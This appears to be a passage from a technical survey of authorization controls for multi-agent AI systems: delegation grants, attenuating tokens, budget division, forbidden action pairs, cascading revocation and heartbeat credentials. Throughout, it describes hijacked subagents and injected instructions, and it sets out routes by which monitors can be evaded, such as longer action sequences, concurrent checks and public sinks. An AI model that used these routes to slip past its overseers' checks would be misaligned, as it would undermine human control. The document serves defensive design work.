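The machine-checked proofs concern the code of individual forwarders and membranes. Several recent agent designs have no forwarders and instead record each agent's permissions in a grant. Ordinary software compares each new grant with the one it came from, which makes it possible to prove limits on a whole chain without knowing anything about the agents in it.

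### A child grant no wider than its parent

DelegateGuard is a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every protected action before it happens. Tran-Truong and colleagues define a grant in it as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the purpose. L contains the labels of the data the agent may move, O the operations it may perform, and S the sinks, meaning the destinations to which it may send data. The number d limits how many more levels of delegation may follow, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant. Purposes are strings, and `contract.summarize/format` is within `contract.summarize` because it extends it after a slash.

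The monitor creates a child grant G′ from a grant G only if G′ ⊑ G, which means that

p′ is within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d.

With a reviewer added to their contract example, the grants could look like this:

| | Orchestrator | Reviewer | Formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/review` | `contract.summarize/review/format` |
| Labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
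| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | User, internal notes | User | User |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a hijacked reviewer asks for a formatter that can also send data to an outside web address, the monitor rejects the request before the formatter exists.

We can prove by induction that no descendant exceeds the root. Take a chain G₀, G₁, …, Gₙ, where G₀ is the root grant and the monitor created each later grant from the one before it. We need to show that Gₙ ⊑ G₀ for every n ≥ 1. For n = 1, this is the rule itself. Suppose it holds for n and the monitor creates Gₙ₊₁ from Gₙ. Every operation in Oₙ₊₁ is in Oₙ by the rule, and every operation in Oₙ is in O₀ by assumption, so Oₙ₊₁ ⊆ O₀. The same reasoning covers labels and sinks. The new purpose extends one already within p₀, and the depth has gone down again,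 so Gₙ₊₁ ⊑ G₀. Since d is a whole number and can't fall below zero, the chain has at most d₀ delegations.

Before each action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant, that the action's purpose, operation, labels and sink all fall within it, and that nobody has revoked it or any grant above it. Any action the monitor allows is therefore also within the root grant.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use signed tokens instead of a table. Each token covers one action on one resource in one session, with a budget b of calls and an expiry time e. A delegated token must have the same action and resource as its parent, and must satisfy

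b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

These relations are also transitive, so the same induction works. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A supervisor can't narrow that token to a smaller resource, so it limits a worker mainly by choosing which tokens to delegate. When the worker calls a tool, a gateway follows the signatures from the worker's token back to the root and checks the narrowing at every hop.

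These rules limit how much authority an agent can delegate, but they don't make it delegate less than the limit. The orchestrator can still give the reviewer every label, operation and sink it has, as long as the depth goes down by one. The limit is also too loose if the root grant is too broad. In DelegateGuard, a trusted adapter turns the user's task into the root grant, and if that grant includes a public web address, every descendant may receive the address too. An agent that stays running for two jobs can also hold grants from two roots, which together give it more authority than either root allows.

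The formatter's authority can exceed the permissions listed in its grant. For example, if the reviewer emails whatever the formatter returns, the formatter controls what those emails say. But the reviewer's emails must also pass the monitor, so this route can't give the formatter more authority than the root grant allows. That limit fails if agents can act without the monitor, as they can with a command line under the user's account.

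### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that carries its own restrictions, and whoever holds it can add more without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for cloud services as a more flexible kind of web cookie. A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, HMAC(k, m), which turns a key k and a message m into a short string. Anyone who has k can recompute the string, but nobody can work out k from the string.

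The service picks a secret root key K and a public identifier, id. It computes a first signature and then uses each signature as the key for the next restriction:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the i-th restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat. A macaroon consists of the identifier, the list of caveats and only the last signature.

In the contract case, the contract store issues a macaroon to the orchestrator, and two delegations follow:

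```
store issues to orchestrator:    s0 = HMAC(K, id)
                                 s1 = HMAC(s0, "document = contract")
orchestrator gives to reviewer:  s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
reviewer gives to formatter:     s3 = HMAC(s2, "clause in 4..9")
```

The formatter receives the identifier, all three caveats and s₃. When it asks for clause 5, the store recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₃ and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

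Suppose a hijacked formatter tries to read clause 12 by deleting the last caveat. The shortened list needs the signature s₂, which the formatter never received and can't compute from s₃. Adding "operation = write" doesn't help either, because the store requires all the caveats to hold and no request is both a read and a write. If Cᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy cᵢ, a macaroon with n caveats permits C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ. A chain of caretakers produces the same intersection, but with a macaroon no forwarder has to stay running.

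A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. Birgisson and colleagues address this with third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from another service. For example, the orchestrator could require proof from the harness that the caller is the reviewer's process. The orchestrator picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one that the harness can open and one that the store can open. The harness checks the caller and uses the key to sign a second, short-lived macaroon. The caller ties the second macaroon to the first, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere, and sends both macaroons to the store.

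The keyed hash is fast, but only a service that knows K can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can also create one with no restrictions. If ten tool servers had to check the same macaroon, each could forge it. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) gives this as a reason to use something else for agents. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older certificate systems such as SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption.

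In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) proposes a version that uses public-key signatures. Any tool server can check the chain with the root issuer's public key, but it can't use that key to create tokens. A token lists the tools an agent may call and the limits on their arguments. The agent also has to sign each call with its own private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. Each new token restates its limits instead of adding to a list, so the server must be able to tell whether one limit is at least as strict as another. Niyikiza therefore defines a fixed set of limit types that software can compare. This proposal and Asor's, which is meant to converge with it, are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not adopted standards.

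### Narrowing a token or asking for a new one

OAuth 2.0, the standard that South and colleagues build on, already lets an agent get a narrower token through Token Exchange. The reviewer sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a weaker one for the formatter. The server can record the chain of agents in the new token, but *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain does not narrow the authority, so somebody still has to decide what to remove at each hop.

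| Method | What the reviewer does to delegate | Where the formatter's request goes |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | Runs a forwarder | Through the reviewer's forwarder |
| Token Exchange | Asks the authorization server for a token | Directly to the contract store |
| Macaroon or Niyikiza's token | Adds restrictions itself | Directly to the contract store |

Niyikiza objects that Token Exchange needs a round trip at every hop and makes delegation depend on the server being available. This matters when agents from several companies work together or have a poor connection. Inside one company's harness, the delay hardly matters, and central issuing has the advantage that the server gets the request before the formatter starts, so it can refuse the delegation or limit the number of children. If the reviewer narrows a token offline, the orchestrator may have no record of the formatter until the formatter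 tries to read the contract.

### Intersecting the permissions of everyone involved

Software can compute what the whole chain allows instead of rejecting a grant that is too wide. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the capability sets along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. The intersection contains only what every set in it contains, so if the orchestrator couldn't send mail, the formatter can't either, even if a reviewer writes "may send mail" into the formatter's grant. Tallam argues for the design's properties but doesn't prove them formally.

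*Bounded Agents* also intersects the parent's authority at each hop, but with a scope the platform has set for the child's role. If the formatter's role covers only changing text, the reviewer can't give it access to the mailbox, even if the reviewer has that access. Unlike the rule G′ ⊑ G, this forces authority to shrink if the roles are defined narrowly.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, go beyond the chain of delegation and include everyone whose information influenced the action. A principal in their model is a user or agent that can write such information. If X is the set of principals that influenced an action, the monitor allows only the actions in

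Permitted(X) = {a : every u in X may do a}.

Adding principals cannot enlarge this set, because any action permitted to everyone in the larger group was already permitted to everyone in the original group.

This applies to confused deputies. Suppose the contract came from another company and contains an instruction for the reviewer to delete a file in the code repository. Once the reviewer has read the contract, the other company is in X. That company may not delete files there, so the monitor blocks the deletion without having to recognize the instruction as an attack.

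The rule also blocks useful work. If the user asks one agent to summarize the contract and fix a typo in the repository, the agent must fix the typo before it reads the contract, or the fix will fail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning the order of reading and acting, or moving risky reading into an isolated branch. Subagents suit this approach because a reviewer can read the contract without exposing the orchestrator to its influence until the summary comes back. Some tasks have no safe order, such as updating the repository with a date from the contract when the other company has no right to change the repository.

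The theorem requires the monitor to check every action against current permissions when it happens. The record of influences must also be complete. If a user copies the hostile clause into a new document and the system lists only the user as its author, X will omit the other company. The theorem doesn't cover messages or data leaks, so it doesn't rule out the reviewer emailing the contract out. It also doesn't rule out two principals working together if each has permission for the action.

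### Budgets that multiply

Budgets raise a problem that comparing each child with its parent doesn't solve. *Bounded Agents* has the most explicit rule for a single chain. The platform gives every resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems an action could affect, how hard it would be to undo and how sensitive the data is. Each agent i has a ceiling βᵢ on the total score it may use up and a count γᵢ of what has been used. The resources it can still reach, called its maximal blast radius, are

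BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − γᵢ},

where Rᵢ is the set of resources in its scope. The theorem states that BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁ at every hop.

The proof starts from the fact that delegation intersects scopes, so Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁. The child's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and the child inherits its parent's count as a minimum, so βᵢ − γᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ − γᵢ₋₁. The parent therefore has the scope and remaining allowance to use any resource that the child can use.

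The paper's default lowers each subagent's ceiling to 70% of its parent's. Suppose the orchestrator starts with a ceiling of 1 and has changed one calendar entry, which uses 0.14 of it under the paper's sample scores. The remaining 0.86 is enough to send an outside email (0.78). A reviewer spawned now has 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56 left, too little for the email but enough to use a shared document (0.40). A formatter below it has 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35, too little for either. The theorem doesn't require a reduction, so without the 70% rule the limit could stay the same at every depth.

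The theorem continues to hold only if whatever the parent spends after spawning the child also counts against the child. Otherwise, the child could have more left than its parent. The theorem also compares agents only along one chain, so two reviewers could each inherit the same unspent 0.56 and use it separately.

A depth limit doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how many children each agent can have. With a depth of 2 and ten children per agent, an orchestrator can have 10 + 100 = 110 descendants. If each one gets a token for 100 calls, they can make 11,000 calls in total, even though every token satisfies b′ ≤ b.

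Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study this problem in agents that replace or copy themselves. In their example, an agent that may spend 100 units forks into two, and each copy passes a check against the original grant. Together they can now spend 200. Their solution is to divide the remaining budget instead of copying it. If a parent with budget b has spent s, its k children must satisfy

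b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ b − s.

The parent stops the moment its children start, so it can't spend its share again. An orchestrator that has spent 30 of its 100 units can fork into two agents with 40 and 30. If the agent with 40 spends 10, its own children can have at most 30 between them.

The total stays within the root grant because nothing can raise it. Let T be everything spent so far plus everything that active agents have left. Spending moves units from one part of T to the other, a fork passes on no more than the parent had left, and stopping an agent can only lower T. T therefore never exceeds the original 100, however many agents there are.

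An ordinary orchestrator keeps working after it spawns a reviewer, so it doesn't fit this scheme exactly. The scheme could treat the continuing orchestrator as one of the children and give it a share. Permissions are also harder to divide than units. The general model counts how many agents hold each permission, but Zhu and Wang's implementation forbids two active agents from holding the same permission, so two reviewers couldn't read the contract at once.

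They also set a separate limit on everything a population of agents holds at one time. This limit still applies when somebody issues a new root grant, so repeated grants can't raise the population's current exposure indefinitely.

Zhu and Wang's proofs assume a reliable ledger that records every fork, makes each change in a single step and checks every protected action. Offline tokens have no such ledger. If the reviewer gives two formatters copies of a token for 100 calls and they use different servers, neither server has a record of how many calls the other has allowed. If only the contract store accepts the token, the store can keep the count. Companies that need firm limits on spending or sending therefore need a shared record, even if they use offline tokens for everything else.

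### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden one

An agent that may both read the contract and post public comments can publish the contract while staying within all these limits. Sometimes a single grant allows this. DelegateGuard keeps labels and sinks in separate sets, so a grant with the labels "contract" and "release notes" and the sinks "user" and "public comment" permits all four pairings, including the contract in a public comment. A separate grant for each task would permit only the two pairings the user intended. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by specifying the operation, resource, destination and purpose of each permitted effect together.

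An AGENTCAP policy can forbid specific combinations of capabilities, and the policy engine refuses to issue a token that would complete a forbidden combination within a session. Before deployment, a separate tool lists the dangerous pairs that the policy still allows, such as access to sensitive data and an outside channel.

*Bounded Agents* instead restricts what agents do over a session. A scope there has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X): the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and a set X of pairs of action types that must not both happen. Delegation combines two scopes as

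S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions shrink along the chain of grants, while prohibitions accumulate and no subagent can remove them. The monitor records the types of action taken in the session and blocks any action that would complete a pair in X, the set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session.

The theorem, called Composition Soundness, assumes that, for each forbidden outcome, X contains at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. Under this assumption, no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Any sequence that did would have to include both actions of a pair in X. When an agent proposed the second, the first would already be in the history, so the monitor would refuse the later action.

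In the contract case, X could contain the pair "read confidential, post publicly". The reviewer reads the contract, and the release writer later tries to post a comment on the repository. The monitor blocks the post, even if the text reached the release writer through a shared disk that the monitor doesn't track. It also blocks the post if the release writer has never seen the contract and is only announcing a new version. The user can allow a pair in advance by declaring a task that needs both actions, but this removes the protection for that pair.

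The theorem assumes that X, which people have to write, is complete. In one benchmark, leaving a single pair out of X let through two-fifths of the data-stealing attacks. An attacker can also take a longer route that uses no pair in X, such as reading the contract, copying it into an internal file and sending the file through an internal channel. *Bounded Agents* handles this with longer forbidden sequences, such as "read, write, send", which people also have to think of. The monitor looks for the actions in that order, even if others come between them.

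The monitor also has to handle one proposal at a time. If the reviewer's read and the release writer's post arrive together and the monitor checks both against a history that includes neither, both can pass, much like the race in the caretaker. The history ends with the session, so an agent that reads the contract in one session can post it in the next. The proofs in *Bounded Agents* are short and easy to follow, but nobody has checked them by machine.

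Some combinations don't involve a forbidden action. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers a relationship that no single source reveals. A list of forbidden pairs could stop the assistant from reading certain sources together, but it would also prevent much of the work people want assistants to do. The review identifies the lack of limits on such aggregation as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorization.

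### A permitted destination that outsiders can read

If the user wants the agent to post a public comment, a monitor that can't see the content or amount of data can't prevent leaks through such a sink. This result is Proposition 1 in Tran-Truong and colleagues' paper, and it covers monitors that decide by the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants.

To prove this, suppose the monitor allows a harmless comment. If the comment's text is replaced with the secret and everything else stays the same, the monitor decides from the same information as before, so it allows this comment too. Anyone who can read the sink can now read the secret.

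The same argument applies to a monitor that also uses the session's history, since the two comments can follow identical histories. Such a monitor can either forbid all public comments after the agent has read the contract or allow the leak.

The proof assumes that the secret carries labels that the grant allows. The monitor could stop the leak if the contract's text kept its "confidential" label however an agent reworded it, and if the grant for public comments excluded that label. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted connectors attach the labels. Its developers also tested attacks in which agents declare their own labels, which lets a hijacked agent leave "confidential" off. Even perfect labels don't settle cases where the task requires public comment on confidential material. The developers' example is a code reviewer that has to comment on a change in a public repository without revealing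 the security flaw behind it.

Software must therefore search outgoing comments for secrets, or a person must approve the exact wording in a trusted step. Software will miss some paraphrases and block some harmless comments, and approval takes people's time. For an occasional public comment, it is simpler to let the agent send the text only to the user, who can read it and then post it.

### The five routes by which authority builds up

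The results cover the five routes unevenly:

| Route | What limits it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance from the parent | Child grants can't exceed the root; role scopes in *Bounded Agents* force narrowing; Zhu and Wang's allocation stops budgets from multiplying | Without role scopes, a parent can still pass on nearly everything |
| Access kept after a task | AGENTCAP's expiry times, call budgets and session limits | Access continues until a limit is reached or somebody withdraws it |
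| Transfer between siblings | DelegateGuard checks the holder; AGENTCAP ties tokens to a chain and session; Niyikiza's tokens need the holder's private key | A plain macaroon works for anyone, and a sibling can always act as a proxy |
| Dangerous combinations | Composition Soundness, if X is complete and checks run one at a time | Later sessions, inferences from several sources, and public sinks that the task needs |
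| Acting for an agent with less authority | Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's intersection, if the record of influences is complete | Messages and leaks of data |

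## What must stop when a delegation is withdrawn

Turning off a caretaker cuts off every agent whose access goes through it, and the orchestrator doesn't need to know which agents those are. Grants stored in a table or a token have no such switch, so when someone withdraws one, software has to work out which later grants depended on it. This is harder if an agent holds the same permission from two parents. The agents that lose authority may also have started work that is still pending at an outside service.

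### Revoking a grant as if it had never happened

In the 1970s, database designers faced the problem of several parents. In IBM's relational database System R, the creator of a table could grant other users privileges on it, such as reading or deleting rows, and let them pass those privileges on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defines revocation as leaving the system's record of privileges as if the revoked grant had never been made.

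When the orchestrator revokes the reviewer's permission to read the contract, the formatter also loses the access that the reviewer passed on to it, because the reviewer could not have passed it on without the orchestrator's permission. But if the reviewer already had the same permission from an independent source when it gave the formatter access, both agents keep their access.

System R gets this result without replaying the whole history. It gives every grant a time and runs a short recursive procedure:

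```
revoke(holder, privilege, grantor):
    delete the grant of privilege from grantor to holder
    m = time of the earliest grant of privilege that holder
        still has and may pass on (or now, if there is none)
    for each grant of privilege that holder made before m:
        revoke(its recipient, privilege, holder)
```

System R records the time of each grant because grants can form a circle. Suppose the orchestrator authorizes the reviewer at time 5, the reviewer authorizes the formatter at 10, the formatter authorizes the reviewer in return at 15, and the reviewer authorizes a translator at 20. If the orchestrator then revokes its grant, the earliest grant the reviewer still holds dates from 15, so System R cancels the one the reviewer made at 10. That leaves the formatter with no authority, so System R also cancels its grant to the reviewer, and then the reviewer's grant to the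 translator. Two hijacked subagents therefore can't keep each other authorized. A check that ignored the times and only looked for another source would find the formatter's grant and leave the reviewer with access, even though the formatter's authority came from the reviewer.

The original design could also revoke too much, because it kept only the earliest of several identical grants between the same two users. Ronald Fagin corrected this in 1978 by recording repeated grants separately. For example, the reviewer gets access from the orchestrator at time 10 and from the user at 30. It authorizes the formatter at 20 and again at 40, but the original system ignores the repeat. When the orchestrator revokes its grant, the system cancels the formatter's access because the recorded grant at 20 came before the user's grant to the reviewer at 30. But the grant at 40 would have been valid without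 the orchestrator, so the formatter should have kept its access.

When a formatter has independent sources of authority, the orchestrator may fail to stop it because a grant it has no record of keeps the formatter authorized. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. Revoking a labeled grant also revokes every privilege passed on from it under that label, even if the recipients have other sources. They compare this to Redell's tree of capabilities. A label suits a formatter that the reviewer spawned for one task, but if many agents share the formatter, the grant is better left unlabeled.

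Some administrators want to revoke one person's authority without revoking what that person granted to others. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a revoke operation that does not cascade, which is what Shapiro wanted for the fired employee. Purdue University's 2005 lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe System R's mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of that time.

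### A formatter that serves two reviewers

The same problem arises when agents share a specialist. In a larger version of the contract case, the orchestrator spawns a legal reviewer and a privacy reviewer. Both delegate to the same formatter, which passes some text to a translator run by another company. The legal reviewer finishes and withdraws its delegation.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority. Let G be the delegation graph, with an arrow from each parent to each child, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that some path of valid delegations connects to a root. If somebody withdraws the link e, the agents that lose authority are

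T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

meaning those that a root could reach before the withdrawal and can't reach after it. These are exactly the agents whose every path from a root used e. If an agent had a path that avoided e, that path would survive and the agent would stay reachable. If all its paths used e, removing e breaks them all. Software can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with the link and once without it.

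One simpler rule, the tree cascade, revokes the child and everything below it. The other, a cascade confined to one organization, does the same only within that organization, because the software there has no record of anything outside it.

| What somebody withdraws | Who should lose authority | Tree cascade revokes | One-organization cascade revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal reviewer's link, while the privacy reviewer's remains | Nobody | Formatter and translator | Formatter |
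| The legal reviewer's link, when the formatter has no other parent | Formatter and translator | Formatter and translator | Formatter |
| Both reviewers' links at once | Formatter and translator | Formatter and translator | Formatter |

The tree cascade needlessly interrupts the privacy reviewer's work. The one-organization cascade can leave the translator authorized when it should have stopped, which is more dangerous.

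Software that handles a single withdrawal correctly can still fail when both links are withdrawn at once. If it checks each link separately against the original graph, it finds that the formatter is still reachable through the other link, so it revokes nobody. For a set R of withdrawn links, it has to compute reach(G) \ reach(G \ R), the agents that are reachable before all the links in R are removed but not after. Processing the links one after another also works, as long as the software updates the graph each time. Liu and colleagues tested the faulty method on 39,991 sets of links in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The mistake is most likely in an emergency, when an operator withdraws many links together.

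VERA and System R can give different results for the same graph, because VERA's definition ignores the order of the grants. Suppose the legal reviewer authorized the formatter at time 5, the formatter authorized the translator at time 10, and the privacy reviewer authorized the formatter at time 15. If the legal reviewer then withdraws its grant, the translator loses access under System R's rule, because the formatter had no other source of authority at time 10. The translator keeps access under VERA's rule, because a path through the privacy reviewer now exists. System R's rule is safer if the legal reviewer was hijacked, since the formatter may have brought in the translator on the legal reviewer's instructions. However, VERA's rule causes less interruption to legitimate work.

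The translator's company must be able to check a revocation without holding the whole delegation graph, so VERA sends it signed evidence. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence contains a path of signed delegations that starts at a root and avoids the withdrawn links. For each agent that loses authority, it contains a signed list of every delegation the agent had accepted, so that the sender can't hide one from a parent that still has authority. A signed roster of all authorized agents prevents the sender from leaving any out. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a service has to do this only when a revocation arrives.

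Liu and colleagues tested the definition on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, some agent had more than one parent. They then withdrew links from the recorded graphs. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another parent, VERA's rule always preserved the agent and a tree cascade always revoked it. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% and the one-organization cascade did so in 49.0%. The one-organization cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct answer crossed an organizational boundary.

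These percentages depend on workflows that the researchers wrote themselves, and the 20 repetitions mostly test whether the software is stable. The researchers also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, which are better evidence that agents share specialists in practice. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 had a node with several parents. However, VERA's definition covers only graphs without cycles, and 29 of the graphs had them, so the researchers could replay withdrawals on only the other 18.

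The definition assumes that any one parent is enough to keep an agent authorized. If a payment agent needs approval from both reviewers, withdrawing either approval should stop it, but the formula would let it continue. VERA also doesn't specify how a revocation reaches the services that must enforce it, and it doesn't protect against an organization that signs conflicting records.

### Why a list of current access isn't enough

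*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why software can't replace the delegation graph with a simpler record, such as a table of which agents are currently authorized, once grants can be revoked. Suppose an orchestrator authorizes a reviewer, which authorizes a formatter. In a second history, the orchestrator has also authorized the formatter directly. Each agent has the same current access in both histories and can reach the same others through delegation. But if the orchestrator revokes the reviewer's grant, the formatter must stop in the first history and may continue in the second.

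The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. In a chain from orchestrator to reviewer to formatter to translator, three shortcuts are possible: orchestrator to formatter, orchestrator to translator, and reviewer to translator. Adding any of them changes nobody's current access, so 2³ = 8 different graphs look the same. For N agents below the root there are

2^(N(N−1)/2)

such graphs. No two of them are interchangeable. To find out whether a shortcut to the translator exists, revoke every other link into the translator and ask whether it may still act. A monitor that treated two of the graphs as one would answer some future question of this kind wrongly.

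Under the rules that Choi and colleagues study, the system can make every later decision from the current direct grants alone. System R's rule also needs the times of those grants, because their order affects who keeps access. When the reviewer loses its own authority, the system can either keep or delete the formatter's link. If it keeps the link, the formatter regains access as soon as somebody authorizes the reviewer again, much as it does when the orchestrator turns a caretaker back on. If it deletes the link, the reviewer has to delegate to the formatter again.

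Ordinary software can easily store all this. A full record of direct grants takes about N² bits per permission, or 1,250 bytes for 100 agents. Language models are less reliable at it. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases with the same current access but opposite correct answers. With only an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long, the models got both answers right in 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. With a trusted decision from the ledger added, they got both right in 15 or 16. Some of the failures occurred because the short extract often left out what a model needed, but models also answered incorrectly from memories that contained enough information. The platform should keep the delegation record outside the agents and give them the answer.

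### Work that is already on its way

Suppose that at four o'clock the reviewer sends the mail service a request to email the summary to an outside lawyer at six. The user cancels the job at five. The orchestrator gets an acknowledgment, revokes the reviewer's token and confirms that its process has exited. If the mail service checked the token only when it accepted the request, the email still goes out at six.

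System R had a small version of this gap. It checked a user's privileges on a table once per transaction, so a revocation had no effect on a transaction that had already passed the check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, looks for such gaps in current services and distinguishes three things that "revoked" might mean:

- Nobody can start new work under the grant.
- No work that started earlier can still cause an effect the user would reject.
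- All work under the grant has stopped.

Santos-Grueiro tested revocation in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers. He paused a write request that had already passed its permission check, deleted the permission, and waited until every server in a test deployment had applied the deletion. When the request resumed, the write still went through. His model of Kafka had missed this because it ended when the servers applied the deletion, before the write itself. He then added a gate that blocks new requests under the revoked permission and reports the revocation as successful only when earlier requests have finished. For the type of write he studied, this prevented writes after revocation without blocking unrelated requests.

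NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are stored or pending while work it has already handed out can still publish results. Santos-Grueiro chose his examples for variety, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

A revocation can also fail to reach the place that enforces it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test in which eight gateways controlled agents' access to files and a database, and two receivers passed revocations on to four gateways each. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender had every sign of success. Yet 112 of 225 calls got through its gateways and took effect, a proportion that reflects the faulty receiver serving half the gateways. When an agent chose its own calls under the same fault, it made 344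 after the revocation, and 145 of them changed something. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls made after the revocation.

### A cut, a fence and an account of messages

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn root grant can no longer cause anything new. They call this state "root-scoped authorization quiescence". It applies to one root grant, so agents may keep working under others. For the scheduled email, the procedure would run as follows:

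1. **Cut.** The ledger of root grants retires the current version of the user's grant, say version 4, in one recorded step. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under version 4. The same step fixes a list of the services where work under the grant may exist and a list of the messages traveling between them.
2. **Fence.** Each service installs a barrier and afterward refuses any action under version 4. The mail service now rejects the six o'clock email when it tries to send it.
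3. **Account of messages.** Every message on the list must have exactly one recorded outcome: a service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
4. **Verdict.** A separate program checks the services' signed reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The services can't all install their fences at the moment of the cut, so an email may leave after the cut but before the mail service installs its fence. The procedure allows this if the mail service issues a receipt showing that it accepted the email before the fence. The services' clocks don't need to agree, because each service orders events only in its own log.

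The account of messages is necessary because each service can be empty when it is checked even though the system as a whole is not. The document converter may report an empty outgoing queue just after it sends a file, and the mail service may report an empty incoming queue just before that file arrives. Both reports are correct, but the mail service can still email the file.

Suppose a colleague's orchestrator uses the same formatter under a separate root grant. Stopping the formatter would interrupt the colleague's job, but leaving it alone could let the cancelled job continue under the colleague's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore record which grant each piece of work relies on. Work that relied on the user's grant may switch to the colleague's only if that grant is sufficient by itself and a fresh authorization covers the same remaining operation. Work that needs both grants must end.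 This goes further than VERA, which determines whether the formatter keeps its authority but doesn't trace which parent each unfinished job came from.

"Not quiescent" means the checker has found something still able to act, such as a pending email with no fence in front of it. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and waiting longer never turns it into success. A service will always produce this verdict if it offers no way to inspect or block pending work and that work has no reliable expiry, because no protocol can then tell from outside whether an email is waiting.

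Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as expected. The most informative ones compare the same late action under different measures:

| Measure | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, then a request from a process with outdated records | 1 | Refused |

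The cut stopped the action only with the fence in place. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 deliberately corrupted traces, even though the researchers had recomputed the checksums to match.

These small tests ran on a local ledger, with harmless records in place of real emails or payments and no outside services. The supporting theorem covers larger systems, but it assumes that the list of services is complete and that each one installs a reliable fence. A company controls whether its own services have such a fence but depends on the provider for others. In MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, cancellation is only a request to stop, so it can't serve as a fence.

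### Short expiry and heartbeats

A simpler approach is to grant authority that expires on its own. A token that lasts 15 minutes needs no revocation message, but a subagent can still use it for up to 15 minutes after the user cancels. A shorter lifetime shortens that window but requires more frequent renewal.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, ties each subagent's credential to regular signed signals from its parent. A service accepts the credential only while the parent's latest signal is fresh, which it can check with a stored public key and its own clock. If the parent stops, every credential below it fails within

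W_max + Δh + ε,

where W_max is the longest time for which a signal counts as fresh, Δh is the time between signals and ε is the possible clock error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an interruption of the parent should propagate down to its subagents. A heartbeat achieves this without a message having to arrive, like Miller's dead man's switch.

To see what this means in practice, take a formatter that makes two calls a second. The settings here are only illustrative:

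| Method | Settings | Longest access after the cutoff | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | Token lasts 15 minutes | 900 seconds | 1,800 |
| Revocation message | Delivery takes 5 seconds; services store permissions for 60 | 65 seconds | 130 |
| Heartbeat | Signal every 5 seconds, fresh for 20; clock error 1 second | 26 seconds | 52 |

The middle row multiplies the rate of calls by the sum of the storage time and the delivery delay, a formula from Liu and colleagues' work on VERA. The formula holds only if the message arrives. Even 52 calls are too many for an agent that can send money, so AGENTCAP's limit of one call per payment token gives better protection there than any time limit in the table.

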